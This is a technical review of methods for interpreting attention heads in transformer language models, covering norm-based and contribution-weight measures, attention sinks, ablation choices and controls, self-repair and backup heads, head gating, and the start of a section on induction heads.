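Norm-based analysis measures the length, or norm, of vectors, including the small constant terms that BERT adds to them. It needs only the model's weights and recorded activations, so it takes little more computation than drawing an attention picture.

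In BERT the two measures gave different results. Clark and colleagues, among others, had found that many heads attend heavily to [SEP], a marker that separates passages. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the vectors at [SEP] tend to be short where the weights are high, with a rank correlation of −0.69. When the two are multiplied, the short vectors largely offset the high weights, so the marker contributes little. This supports Clark and colleagues' suggestion that a head attends to [SEP] when it has no useful information to add. For ordinary words the correlation was close to zero (−0.06), so weights are less systematically misleading there, although the vectors still vary in length.

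Kobayashi and colleagues also compared attention with human annotations. They trained a German-to-English translation model and used its attention to match each English word with its German counterpart. In the best layer, choosing the German word with the highest weight gave an error rate of 29.8%, and choosing the one with the longest contribution gave 25.0%. GIZA++, a dedicated word-alignment program, reached 21.0%. In a second setting, which matched words at a different step of the translation, using length instead of weight reduced the error from 47.7% to 41.4%. However, agreement with human alignments doesn't prove that the translation model relies on them.

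Length also says nothing about direction. In the three-position example, "is" adds nothing to the gap between "blue" and "red", yet its vector could be the longest of the three if it points somewhere irrelevant. Norm-based analysis would then rank it first. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, add the missing factor by measuring how far each contribution points in the same direction as the output it helps to form. For an output vector $o_i$, with $\tilde v_j = W_O W_V x_j$, the contribution weight is

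$$\frac{o_i \cdot a_{ij}\tilde v_j}{\lVert o_i\rVert^2} = a_{ij} \times \frac{\lVert \tilde v_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert} \times \cos(o_i, \tilde v_j)$$

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Contribution weights sum to one, as attention weights do, but they can be negative. The output $o_i$ can be that of one head or of all the heads in a layer together.

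In Llama-3.1-8B, attention weights alone accounted for 5.5% of the variance in contribution weights across all tokens. Excluding the first token of each text raised this to 45%, and multiplying the attention weight by the cosine raised it to 83%. These percentages compare contribution weights with their own factors, so they can't show that contribution weight is the right measure. In a more independent test, Cunningham and Cirone ranked tokens by different measures in four models, zeroed the value vectors of the highest-ranked tokens, and checked how much worse the models predicted text. Raw attention was the worst measure of which tokens mattered. Including length improved it, and including direction gave the largest further gain.

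Even this measure doesn't show whether a head moved the content its label names. It compares each contribution with the layer's output, not with "blue" or any other answer, so a token can score highly by reinforcing something irrelevant to the task. The projection onto $u$ in the three-position example is closer to the evidence needed for a label like "lookup head", and some newer scores for retrieval heads also depend on what the head writes. But none of these quantities shows that later components use what the head writes.

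### Heads that attend to the first token

The first token distorts these figures because softmax makes each head's attention weights sum to one, even when nothing in the text is relevant to that head. Models often put the surplus attention on the first token, or sometimes another position, which researchers call an attention sink. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of heads in LLaMA and other widely used models. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) compared how much each head attends to the first token with how much ablating that head alone affects performance on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Ablating the heads that attended most to the first token consistently had little effect.

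Some heads that attend to a sink do move information, however. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) studied transformers that process images and found two kinds of head with the same attention pattern. In the first kind, the vector at the sink is less than a fifth of the usual length, so the head writes almost nothing when it attends there. In the second, the vector has an ordinary length, and the head uses it to broadcast shared information to many positions at once. Interventions distinguished the two, since zeroing the sink's vector made little difference for the first kind and a clear difference for the second.

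Attention to an empty sink can still matter, because weight that goes there cannot go elsewhere. Fesser and colleagues found that preventing heads of the first kind from attending to their sinks was disruptive, even though the sinks supplied almost nothing. The high weight kept the heads' output small rather than retrieving content from the sinks.

Short value vectors can also have effects. When Cunningham and Cirone shrank the first token's value vector in Llama-3.1-8B toward zero, the model's predictions steadily worsened. That vector tends to point slightly against the other tokens' value vectors, and they argue that it cancels the combined effect of many small, uninformative contributions.

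## Removing the head: methods, measures and controls

Ablation tests directly whether the model depends on a head's output. We run the model on a set of prompts, run it again with the head's output replaced, and measure how much log-probability the right answers lose:

$$\Delta = \overline{\log p}_{\text{intact}} - \overline{\log p}_{\text{ablated}}$$

The bars denote averages over the prompts, and a positive $\Delta$ means the model did worse without the head. Computing $\Delta$ takes only a few lines of code, but the conclusion can depend on the replacement value, where the code inserts it, the measure of damage, and the heads used for comparison.

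### The stand-in value

Later layers read a sum, so some vector has to take the place of the head's output. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros. Mean ablation uses the head's average output over a reference set of prompts. Resample ablation uses the head's output on another prompt, drawn at random. To compare them, write the head's output on prompt $x$ as

$$h(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

where $\mu$ is the average over the reference prompts and $\delta(x)$ is the part that changes from prompt to prompt.

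| Method | What replaces $h(x)$ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | How does the model do with no output from this head at all? |
| Mean | $\mu$ | Does the model need the part that changes from prompt to prompt? |
| Resample | $\mu + \delta(x')$ | Does the model need this prompt's output, or will another prompt's do? |

Zero ablation suits someone who is deciding whether to delete a head. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of heads that emerge in reasoning models during later training, uses it to measure the effect of turning a group of heads off completely, and treats a large effect only as evidence that the group is necessary under complete removal. A label like "lookup head" is mostly a claim about $\delta$, the part of the head's output that changes with the input, since a lookup head should write one thing when the answer is "blue" and another when it is "red". Mean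 and resample ablation test that claim more directly.

In mean ablation, the reference prompts determine what is removed. If the answer to every one of them is "blue", the average output still favours "blue" and the ablation removes nothing important. If they are lookups with various colours as answers, the average loses the particular colour but keeps whatever the prompts share, such as the information that a colour comes next. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* averages over positions as well as prompts, which also removes any part of the head's output that depends on its position in the text.

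Each replacement for the head's output can put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. Later layers have adapted to the head's average output, so zeroing the head removes a constant they may rely on. An average of many outputs may be something the head never produces on any single prompt. A resampled output is one the head does produce, but it may conflict with the other components' outputs on the current prompt.

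A small example shows how much the choice between mean ablation and resampling can matter. Suppose that only "blue" and "red" are possible and each is the answer to half the prompts. The rest of the model gives the right colour a lead of 2 logits, and head 7 adds another 2. The right colour then has a probability of $1/(1+e^{-4})$, or 0.982. Head 7's contributions toward "blue" and "red" average to zero across the prompts, so mean ablation leaves a lead of 2 logits and a probability of 0.881, which raises the loss by 0.11 nats. With resampling, half the replacement outputs come from prompts with the same answer and change nothing. The other half favour the wrong colour, which reduces the lead to zero and raises the loss by 0.68 nats. The average increase is 0.34 nats, three times that from mean ablation, although both methods remove the same information.

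Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the damage from ablation into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information about the prompt, and spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value. To separate the two, they use gradient descent to search for the constant vector that does the least damage. No constant can carry information about the particular prompt, so any further damage from zero, mean or resample ablation must be spoofing. They tested the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task. For the median component, the best constant did 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 11.1% as much as zeroing. By this measure, zeroing exaggerated the importance of a typical component about ninefold.

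The methods also ranked the components differently. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with the one they got by replacing a component's output with its output on the same sentence with other names, which keeps nearly everything except the information in question. The rank correlation was 0.59 for zeroing, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.91 for the best constant. However, a constant fitted to one task can carry information that all the task's prompts share, so replacing a head's output with it may do little damage even if the head contributes to the task.

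In a small 2026 experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, changing the value that replaced a head's output reversed the conclusion. The experimenter trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the residual stream as a long list of features, most of which are inactive at any given token. One feature in layer 12 responded when a word or phrase occurred for the second time. Replacing the output of head L12H3 with zero cut the feature's activation by 57%, which suggested that this head drove it. Replacing the output with its mean instead raised the activation by 7%, and doing this to any head in that layer changed the activation by no more than about 14%.

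These results are compatible if the feature needs the constant part of L12H3's output but not the part that varies across the test prompts. However, the experimenter took the mean over those same prompts, which all contained a repetition, so the mean may have kept some of the signal that the feature responds to. The experiment covered one layer of one model, used artificial prompts, and did not include resampling. The reversal recurred with three separately trained autoencoders, but the percentages come from a single run. They also describe a feature inside the model, not the model's answers, and heads in earlier layers could drive the feature too. The methods agreed on L12H6, whose removal lowered a related feature by about 30% under both.

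### Where the replacement goes in

In October 2026, Huang examined how the remaining choices affect ablation in GPT-2 small. The first concerns the code. Each of the 12 heads in a layer produces a list of 64 numbers, its attention-weighted average of values. The layer joins these into one list of 768 and multiplies it by a single large output matrix. Write $z_k$ for head $k$'s 64 numbers and $W_O^{(k)}$ for the columns of the matrix that apply to them. The layer then adds

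$$W_O z = \sum_{k=1}^{12} W_O^{(k)} z_k$$

to the residual stream. Setting $z_7$ to zero before the multiplication removes head 7's term and leaves the others alone.

The layer's output matrix mixes the heads, so if we cut the 768-number output into 12 slices of 64, each slice contains a piece of every head's contribution. Setting slice 7 to zero therefore removes part of every head's contribution rather than all of head 7's. Suppose a layer has two heads and two output channels. Head A contributes (3, 1), head B contributes (2, 4), and the layer outputs their sum, (5, 5). Removing head A should leave (2, 4), but zeroing the first channel leaves (0, 5), which still includes the 1 from head A and has lost the 2 from head B.

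Huang found this mistake in existing code and measured how much it changed the results. Across the 144 heads, the effects from the wrong method correlated at only 0.057 with those from the right one. The two methods' lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. The methods differed by an average of 0.067 nats per head, more than twice the effect of removing a typical head. In DistilGPT2, a six-layer relative of GPT-2, the correlation was 0.001, and again the top five did not overlap.

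The wrong method also changes the model's output, so a researcher may see plausible numbers and not notice the mistake. Huang's code includes automatic tests to confirm that the correct intervention zeroes only one head's slice of the matrix's input, and that removing the intervention restores the original output exactly. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* checks that every order of removing heads gives the same result once all the heads are gone. This check can expose a skipped head but not a misplaced intervention, because zeroing every slice of the output also removes everything.

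The code printed with the Gemma-2-2B experiment attaches its intervention to the whole attention layer and selects a head from the layer's output. This works only if the layer returns its heads separately, and the printed code doesn't show whether it did.

Researchers also have to choose the token positions at which to remove the head. Quirke zeroed each head at every position in the prompt, as many studies do. If head 7 is labelled as looking up the colour when the model has to answer, removing it only at the final position is a narrower test of that label, because removing it everywhere also removes whatever it does at earlier positions.

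### What to measure

Huang's main task was a simple form of copying. Each prompt gave four common words, a full stop, and the first three words again, and the correct next word was the fourth. For comparison, Huang used addition problems with numbers from 1 to 20. GPT-2 small completed 99.5% of the copying prompts correctly and none of the addition problems.

Accuracy is a poor measure of an ablation's effect when it is already very low or very high. On the additions it is 0.0%, so no ablation can lower it. On the copying prompts it is close to 100%. A severe enough ablation would lower it, but the right word can lose much of its probability and still rank first, which leaves accuracy unchanged.

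Log-probability still changes in both cases. On the copying task, the right word's average log-probability was −0.83 nats, a typical probability of about 0.44. Removing one of the five most important heads lowered the log-probability by 0.41 nats on average, which reduces the typical probability to about 0.29. The right word can easily remain the most probable one at 0.29, so accuracy could stay the same even when the word loses a third of its probability. For the additions, the average was −7.44 nats, a typical probability of about 1 in 1,700.

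The log-probability of an answer is its logit minus a term that depends on the logits of the whole vocabulary:

$$\log p(\text{blue}) = \ell_{\text{blue}} - \log \sum_w e^{\ell_w}$$

The answer's probability can fall because its own score dropped or because the scores of other words rose. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* records these two changes separately, along with the change in the entire output distribution. For a head labeled as doing lookup, a drop in the score for "blue" fits the label better than a general rise in the scores of other words.

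### Fresh prompts

Suppose GPT-2 small's 144 heads all mattered equally and the measured differences between them were noise. The five highest effects would still typically be about two standard deviations above the average, because we picked the highest. If we reported their effects on the same prompts we used to pick them, these heads would look important.

Huang avoided this by splitting 200 copying prompts in half before measuring any head. Huang used one half, the discovery set, only to select the five heads with the largest effects, and measured those heads on the other half, the held-out set. The ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same in both halves (rank correlation 0.974), so it was not an accident of the sample.

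The two halves of the prompt set follow the same template and draw on the same pool of words. Holding data out protects against chance differences between prompts, but it doesn't show that the heads would matter for copying in another format. Huang also tried only one way of splitting the prompts.

### Matched controls

The loss of 0.412 nats mentioned earlier is the average effect of zeroing one of the five heads on the held-out prompts (95% confidence interval 0.353 to 0.474). For comparison, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads, for which the average was 0.029 nats.

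Heads in the first layers may matter more just because every later layer receives their output. Huang therefore drew another 1,000 sets with the same number of heads from each layer as the selected five, leaving out those five. The average rose to 0.051 nats, so the layer makes some difference, but far too little to explain 0.412. None of the 2,000 sets did as much damage as the selected heads. Huang reports p = 0.001 for each comparison, the lowest value 1,000 draws can give, because the formula adds one to both the number of sets that did at least as much damage and the total number of sets.

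Huang built the control sets by averaging effects already measured for single heads. This saves computation, but the experiment never removed five heads together, so the result applies to heads removed one at a time.

A random control can mislead if its heads come from different layers than the heads being tested. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, removing the novelty heads did less damage than removing random heads, but the standard random sets matched only the number of heads, so some of the difference may come from their layers. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) avoids this problem by removing the top 2% of heads in each layer, ranked by a copying score, and comparing the effect with that of removing an equal number of random heads from the same layer.

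If the set of heads is large, it may be impossible to build a layer-matched control, one with the same number of heads in each layer, without reusing heads from the set. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* tests a group of 443 heads in Pythia-2.8B that fills more than half of many layers. Its layer-matched control had to include 222 heads from the group, and removing that control destroyed 90.5% of the model's gain from seeing a block of tokens a second time. Removing 443 heads from outside the group destroyed 2.9%. The layer-matched figure alone would wrongly suggest that the group differs little from other heads.

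In GPT-Neo-125M, removing 32 random heads outside the group of interest eliminated 63.5% of the same gain. This model breaks so easily that a large effect is weak evidence that the particular heads removed matter, and the study treats the result from this model as a caveat.

### Testing whether the damage is specific

Huang's five heads passed every earlier test but did not clearly pass the test of specificity, which subtracts the damage to the additions from the damage to copying. The difference was 0.139 nats, so about 0.27 of the original 0.412 nats, or two thirds, also showed up on the additions, where there is nothing to copy.

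For random sets of heads, the same difference averaged 0.011 nats, with 90% of the sets between −0.130 and 0.163. About 77 of the 1,000 random sets showed a difference at least as large as that of the selected heads, which gives the p = 0.078 reported earlier. Huang then repeated the experiment with 500 prompts per task, having committed beforehand to report the outcome. The damage to copying again exceeded both controls, but the difference between tasks shrank to 0.056 nats and p rose to 0.274.

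Despite this failure, the heads may still serve some tasks more than others. GPT-2 small can't do the additions, so damage there only reflects a change in its predictions about that kind of text. A task that the model performs well would have been a better control. The test can give a positive result, since heads selected by the same procedure in DistilGPT2 passed it, with a difference of 0.492 nats (p = 0.001).

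With several comparison tasks, we can subtract either the largest damage or the average. Quirke subtracts the largest damage to any other type of prompt, which leaves at least 1.875 − 0.486 = 1.389 nats for the five clock-arithmetic heads discussed earlier. Subtracting the average would be more lenient, because a set of heads could still look specific even if removing it ruined performance on one unrelated task.

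The problem extends beyond single heads. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) selected the heads and MLPs that mattered most for each of six tasks in five models. On held-out examples, removing a task's own components usually hurt performance more than removing a random set of the same size and composition. But removing another task's components hurt performance nearly as much as removing the task's own. The difference in accuracy between these two was 0.7 percentage points with one selection method and 5.4 with another, and the conclusion held under both zero and mean ablation. MLPs made up more than 90% of the components the first method selected in the two Gemma models, so this is stronger evidence about MLPs than about heads. It does show that a comparison with random components is a much easier test to pass than a comparison with components selected for a different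 task.

### A large effect without a role

The five heads Huang selected by ablation are L0H0, L0H7, L0H10, L1H3 and L11H0. Four are in the first two layers and one is in the last. None is among the five heads of GPT-2 small with the highest induction scores in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, which are L5H1, L5H5, L6H9, L7H2 and L7H10, all in layers 5 to 7. We might expect the two lists to match, because copying the word that followed an earlier occurrence is what induction heads do.

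*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* independently describes four of Huang's heads. L0H7 is a previous-token head, L0H10 is a duplicate-token head, and L11H0 is a function vector head, whose output compactly encodes the task shown by a prompt's examples. L1H3 has an induction score of 0.00, compared with 0.93 for L5H5. It attends mostly to the first token from at least 90% of positions. For a given current token, nearly all the variation in what L1H3 writes depends on position in the text, so it can hardly be carrying the word to copy. It might still help with copying if later heads use the positional information to determine which word followed which, but no experiment here tests that.

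The heads with the highest induction scores do contribute to copying in the model studied in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, although other heads ranked above them when heads were ablated one at a time. The paper replaced the outputs of its five top-scoring heads with their means, all at once. This removed 60.8% of the gain from repetition, compared with 0.5% for typical layer-matched sets, and raised the loss on ordinary text by only 0.09 nats.

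The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain this. Huang removed heads one at a time, and induction heads can compensate for one another, so each may appear less important than it is. Huang also replaced the heads' outputs with zeros, which in the first layers removes constants that the rest of the model may depend on, and did not repeat the experiment with means. Huang's prompts repeat three words, while the other study's repeat 128 tokens. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that L5H1 contributes much more to the right answer when the repeated stretch is long, so it may contribute little on short prompts. Nobody has varied these factors separately, and Huang reports no individual figures for the induction heads.

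The size of a head's intervention effect did not reveal its role. If Huang had named the five heads after the task that selected them, L1H3 would be called a "copying head" even though it shows no sign of copying. Huang instead claims that, on held-out data, intervening on the heads has a larger effect than intervening on matched controls, and leaves open how specific the effect is and what mechanism produces it.

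| Error | How it shows itself |
|---|---|
| Zeroing a slice of the layer's output instead of one head | The effects bear almost no relation to those from zeroing the head before the output matrix |
| Mistaking harm from the stand-in for loss of information | The effect shrinks, disappears or reverses under another stand-in |
| Averaging over prompts that share the signal under test | Mean ablation has little effect until the reference prompts vary in that respect |
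| Using accuracy at its floor or ceiling | Accuracy stays the same while log-probability falls |
| Selecting and testing heads on the same prompts | The effect shrinks on new prompts |
| Using a poorly matched control | The comparison changes when the control heads come from the same layers, or from outside the tested group |
| Treating general damage as a special function | Unrelated tasks suffer about as much |
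| Naming a head after the task that selected it | The head's attention or output doesn't fit the name |

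## When removing the head changes little

Suppose head 7 attends to "blue" and writes "blue" into the residual stream, but the model answers almost as well without it. This is evidence that the model doesn't need head 7, but it doesn't refute the label, because the head may still have contributed when it was present. As with the idle and redundant heads discussed earlier, head 7 may be unused on these prompts, or other heads may do the same work in parallel. Other heads may also compensate only when we remove head 7. Researchers call this self-repair, and they call the compensating heads backup heads.

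Scores taken from the intact model can't always distinguish a backup head from an idle one. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Conditional Co-Ablation* by constructing a model in which two heads have the same activations and gradients, and neither has an effect when ablated alone. Once the main heads are removed, only one of the two matters.

To tell the three situations apart, we have to intervene on other heads too. We can remove them along with head 7, or freeze them at the outputs they had in the intact run.

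| Experiment | Idle head | Parallel heads | Backup heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove head 7 alone | No effect | Little effect | Little effect |
| Watch the other heads as head 7 goes | They write the same as before | They write the same as before | They write more toward the answer |
| Remove head 7 and freeze the others | No effect | Little effect | Large effect |
| Remove head 7 and the others together | Same as removing the others alone | More than the separate effects add up to | More than the separate effects add up to |

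Real cases can be mixtures of these.

### Direct effect, compensation and total effect

What a head writes can affect the logits directly or by changing what later components write. The direct effect of removing a head is the change in the output when we freeze all later components. The total effect is what an ordinary ablation measures, with the later components free to respond. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference:

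$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta_{\text{total}} - \Delta_{\text{direct}}$$

Here is an invented example with the bicycle prompt. The numbers are contributions to the gap between the logits of "blue" and "red".

| Component | Intact model | Head 7 zeroed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 7 | 2.0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| A backup head | 0.3 | 1.3 | +1.0 |
| A head that suppresses the answer | −0.8 | −0.2 | +0.6 |
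| Everything else | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Gap | 3.0 | 2.6 | −0.4 |

The direct effect is −2.0, the total effect is −0.4, and self-repair is −0.4 − (−2.0) = 1.6. If "blue" and "red" are the only options, the probability of "blue" falls from 0.953 to 0.931, and a researcher might conclude that head 7 hardly matters. Freezing the other two heads prevents self-repair, so the gap drops to 1.0 and the probability to 0.731. Freezing only the backup head gives a gap of 1.6, which is 1.0 lower than with neither head frozen, so the backup head accounts for 1.0 of the 1.6 logits of self-repair.

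A head with zero direct effect on the model's output can still have a large total effect, because it can affect the output entirely by changing where later heads attend.

### Backup heads in the indirect object identification circuit

Researchers first found backup heads in the Mary-and-John task, where the right answer is the name that occurs only once. GPT-2 small scores the right name above the other in 99.3% of prompts, by an average of 3.56 logits. Wang and colleagues worked backward from the output and described a circuit (a set of components responsible for a behaviour) of 26 heads. In outline, some heads detect that "John" is repeated. The S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) use this to steer the name movers' attention away from "John", and the name movers then copy the remaining name.

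Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three name movers with their averages on prompts containing three unrelated names. This should have ruined the model's performance, but the logit gap shrank by only 5%. They then repeated their search for heads with a direct effect on the output, this time in the altered model, and called the eight strongest "backup name movers".

In the intact model, four of these eight heads closely resembled name movers, two copied both names equally, and two favoured the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. "Backup" therefore describes how these heads respond to damage on one task. Rushing and Nanda point out that on more general text, backup name movers sometimes move names even when nothing is ablated.

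Gong and colleagues later measured how much the backup heads take over when the name movers are removed. On their prompts, removing the three name movers reduced the gap from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the backup heads' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together had 1.9 times the effect of removing each separately and adding the results. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the backup heads, the gap fell by a further 0.57 logits. Freezing random sets of eight heads reduced it by 0.27 on average, but the reduction varied so much (±0.37) that this comparison is weaker evidence than the joint removal.

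The backup heads also led Wang and colleagues to a stricter test of a circuit, which they call completeness. They remove the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, then check whether the two still perform alike. A circuit that omits the backup heads fails when the name movers are removed, because only the whole model still performs well. The 26-head circuit passed when they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for bad cases, they found subsets whose removal left the circuit and the model 3.09 logits apart, 87% of the original gap, so the published circuit is still incomplete.

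### Heads that work against the answer

The circuit also contains the two negative name movers, which attend to "Mary" and lower its logit. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads keep the model from making confident mistakes, which training penalises heavily. McDougall and colleagues explained one of them, L10H7, more fully as copy suppression. After "All's fair in love and", for example, the earlier layers predict "love" again, and L10H7 attends to the first "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

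To measure how much of L10H7 this mechanism explains, McDougall and colleagues kept only the part of the head's output that suppressed the words it attended to, and only for the words that earlier layers predicted most strongly. This reduced head retained 76.9% of L10H7's effect on the model's predictions on web text. That is unusually broad support for a head label, though about a quarter of the effect remains unexplained.

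Copy suppression also accounts for part of the self-repair in the Mary-and-John task. Without the name movers, less of the signal for "Mary" reaches the negative heads, so they suppress "Mary" less. McDougall and colleagues compared every later head's contribution before and after removing the name movers, and the two negative heads supplied 39% of the total increase. The name movers' output normally makes the backup heads attend less to the names, so without it the backup heads attend to the names more and copy them.

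The distinction between suppressing and backup heads matters when we interpret a small total effect. In the numerical example, the suppressing head cancels 0.6 of the 2.0 logits that head 7 writes, so head 7's net contribution to the intact model is only 1.4, and ablation correctly excludes the 0.6. The backup head cancels nothing in the intact model, where it just writes less. It adds 1.0 after head 7 is removed, which makes head 7 look less important than it was.

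### How much models compensate

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They removed one whole layer at a time on 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as which sport an athlete played. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that read from it. When they removed attention layers in the middle of the model, later components restored about 70% of the lost logit. A later attention layer often wrote more, and later MLPs that had been lowering the top answer's logit lowered it less.

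Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. The Hydra experiments found self-repair in Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained without dropout, so self-repair can't depend on it. However, those experiments removed whole layers, so they provide little evidence about any single head.

Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads in several model families on ordinary text. They found self-repair for many heads in later layers, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so the model predicted the right token more strongly without the head.

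Rushing and Nanda found self-repair even where no later head or MLP could have responded. It came from the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the unembedding. Removing a head often shrinks the stream, so the division magnifies what remains. On the tokens where a head mattered most, this restored roughly 30% of the head's direct effect on average. They treat the figure as a rough guide because such fractions are hard to summarise. Some apparent self-repair is therefore due to this rescaling, not to another head compensating for the removed one.

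Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured these sources separately on the Mary-and-John task. When they zeroed ten heads in GPT-2 XL, 0.97 logits were restored in total. Other heads and MLPs restored 0.51, weaker copy suppression restored 0.32, and normalisation accounts for most of the rest. They also removed heads with a combined direct effect of 0.5 logits from models of different sizes. Pythia-410M recovered all of it and ended slightly above its original logit gap, while Pythia-12B lost 0.38. A null result in a small model may therefore hide a larger direct effect than the same result in a large one, at least on this task.

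In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) conclude that several later heads in GPT-2 small already counteract the name movers in the intact model, and that ablation only removes this opposition. They therefore dispute the implication of "self-repair" that the model detects damage and reacts to it. Instead of deleting the signal from two name movers, they moved it step by step toward its value on the same prompt with the names exchanged. A head that switches on only after a loss should stay flat for a while and then rise. Seven of the ten later heads they could test, including five of the seven backup name movers, instead changed roughly linearly.

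The evidence covers only ten heads on this task and doesn't rule out other smooth curves. It does fit with the backup heads already contributing 0.57 logits before anyone removed the name movers. Whichever account is right, the total effect of ablating a head can be much smaller than the head's direct contribution to the answer.

### Fitting gates to all heads at once

If a head's effect depends on which other heads are present, we might study all of them together. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, multiply the output of each head $h$ by a gate $g_h$ between 0 and 1. They leave the model's weights alone and adjust the gates by gradient descent to minimise

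$$-\sum_{(x,y)} \log p(y \mid x, g) \;-\; \lambda \sum_h \sigma^{-1}(g_h)$$

The first sum rewards gates that make the correct text $y$ more probable after the prompt $x$. In the second, $\sigma^{-1}$ increases with $g_h$, so a positive $\lambda$ gently pushes gates toward 1 and a negative $\lambda$ pushes them toward 0. Nam and colleagues first fit the gates with $\lambda = 0$, then continue fitting from that result twice, once with a positive $\lambda$ and once with a negative one. A head is *facilitating* if its gate stays high even when $\lambda$ is negative, and *interfering* if its gate stays low even when $\lambda$ is positive. A head is *irrelevant* if its gate moves whichever way $\lambda$ pushes it.

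The method needs no specially constructed pairs of prompts, and it finds heads that matter in combination. But a head it labels "irrelevant" may be either idle or replaceable by another head. If two heads do the same work, fitting the gates can close one head's gate and leave the other's open, which makes the first head look irrelevant.

Repeating the fit from different random seeds can reveal replaceable heads, which should be facilitating in some runs and irrelevant in others. In Llama-3.1-8B, Nam and colleagues found that 68.5% of heads were facilitating for syntax questions in at least one of ten runs, but only 1.4% in all ten. For mathematics, the figures were 75.0% and 25.3%. They infer that many different sets of heads are sufficient for a task. The fitting procedure could also cause some of the variation, so a role found in a single run is weak evidence about a head.

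The roles also depend on the task. L10H7 makes the right answer less likely in the Mary-and-John task but improves GPT-2 small's predictions on ordinary text, so "interfering" can't be a fixed property of a head. A head that is "facilitating" on written mathematics problems might help with arithmetic, reading English or formatting the answer.

Nam and colleagues trained gates on five word tasks, such as giving antonyms, to stop the model from inferring the task from examples while still letting it follow a written instruction. On a sixth task, accuracy with examples fell to zero. Accuracy with an instruction often stayed close to normal, but for turning singular nouns into plurals it dropped from 98% to 21%. This suggests that the two abilities rely partly on different heads. *Causal Head Gating* can therefore find heads worth labelling, but it doesn't show what any of them computes, as Nam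 and colleagues acknowledge. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) uses the same three roles to choose which heads to intervene on when a model makes overconfident errors.

### When self-repair is a fair explanation

Someone defending any head's label can attribute a small ablation effect to self-repair, meaning that other heads compensated for the one removed. They could say this even of a head that does nothing. If they also treat a large effect as evidence that head 7 matters, no ablation could count against that claim.

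Someone who appeals to self-repair should therefore name the heads that compensate and predict what will happen to them. Head 7 must have an effect worth replacing, either directly on the answer in the intact model or on particular later heads that affect the answer. Removing head 7 should then make the named heads contribute more, and freezing them should restore most of the damage they were hiding. Removing them together with head 7 should do more harm than the sum of the separate removals. Freezing or removing comparable heads should not have these effects. Researchers should also hold the final normalisation constant, so that rescaling isn't mistaken for a backup head, and choose the compensating heads on different prompts from those used to test them.

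Parallel heads don't change when head 7 is removed, so the evidence has to come from removing the heads together instead. For example, in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, ablating five induction heads had less effect in GPT-2-large than in any other model. A claim that those heads matter in GPT-2-large has to rest on removing more of the group.

Gong and colleagues ran a good control for their method, which ranks each head by how much its ablation effect grows once the main heads are removed. With the three name movers removed, the ranking separated the known backup heads from other heads with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When they instead removed 16 other trios of heads, matched to the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output, the score averaged 0.40. The backup heads were therefore responding to the loss of the name movers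 in particular rather than to general damage.

The ranking was less informative outside this circuit. Across twelve tests on four kinds of heads, its correlation with directly measured repair was positive in eleven but averaged only 0.12. A high rank is a reason to run the freezing test on a head, but it can't replace the test.

Some heads may have no backup. Rushing and Nanda report, from informal observation, that previous-token heads and induction heads don't seem to be self-repaired. If head 7 has no direct effect, influences no later head that matters, and removing it along with its plausible substitutes does no more damage than removing the substitutes alone, the best explanation is that it contributes nothing on these prompts. We should then drop the label, however well it fits the attention pattern.

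## Induction heads and learning from examples in the prompt

Given the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a language model can answer "Cairo". It has to infer from the examples that the task is to name capitals, and it does so without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning, and they call a prompt with a few worked examples a few-shot prompt. An influential hypothesis attributes this ability to induction heads. But a head could fit the label by matching and copying repeated tokens without being the way a model learns from examples. Literal copying can't produce "Cairo", for instance, because the word isn't in the prompt.

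### The 2022 hypothesis

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be the mechanism for most in-context learning in large transformers. They suggested that the same heads also complete looser patterns, in which the earlier tokens are similar to the current ones but not identical. They measured in-context learning on ordinary text instead of on tasks. Models predict later tokens better because they have more context to draw on, so the measure compares the loss (minus the log-probability of the correct token) at the 50th and 500th tokens:

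$$\text{token-loss difference} = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

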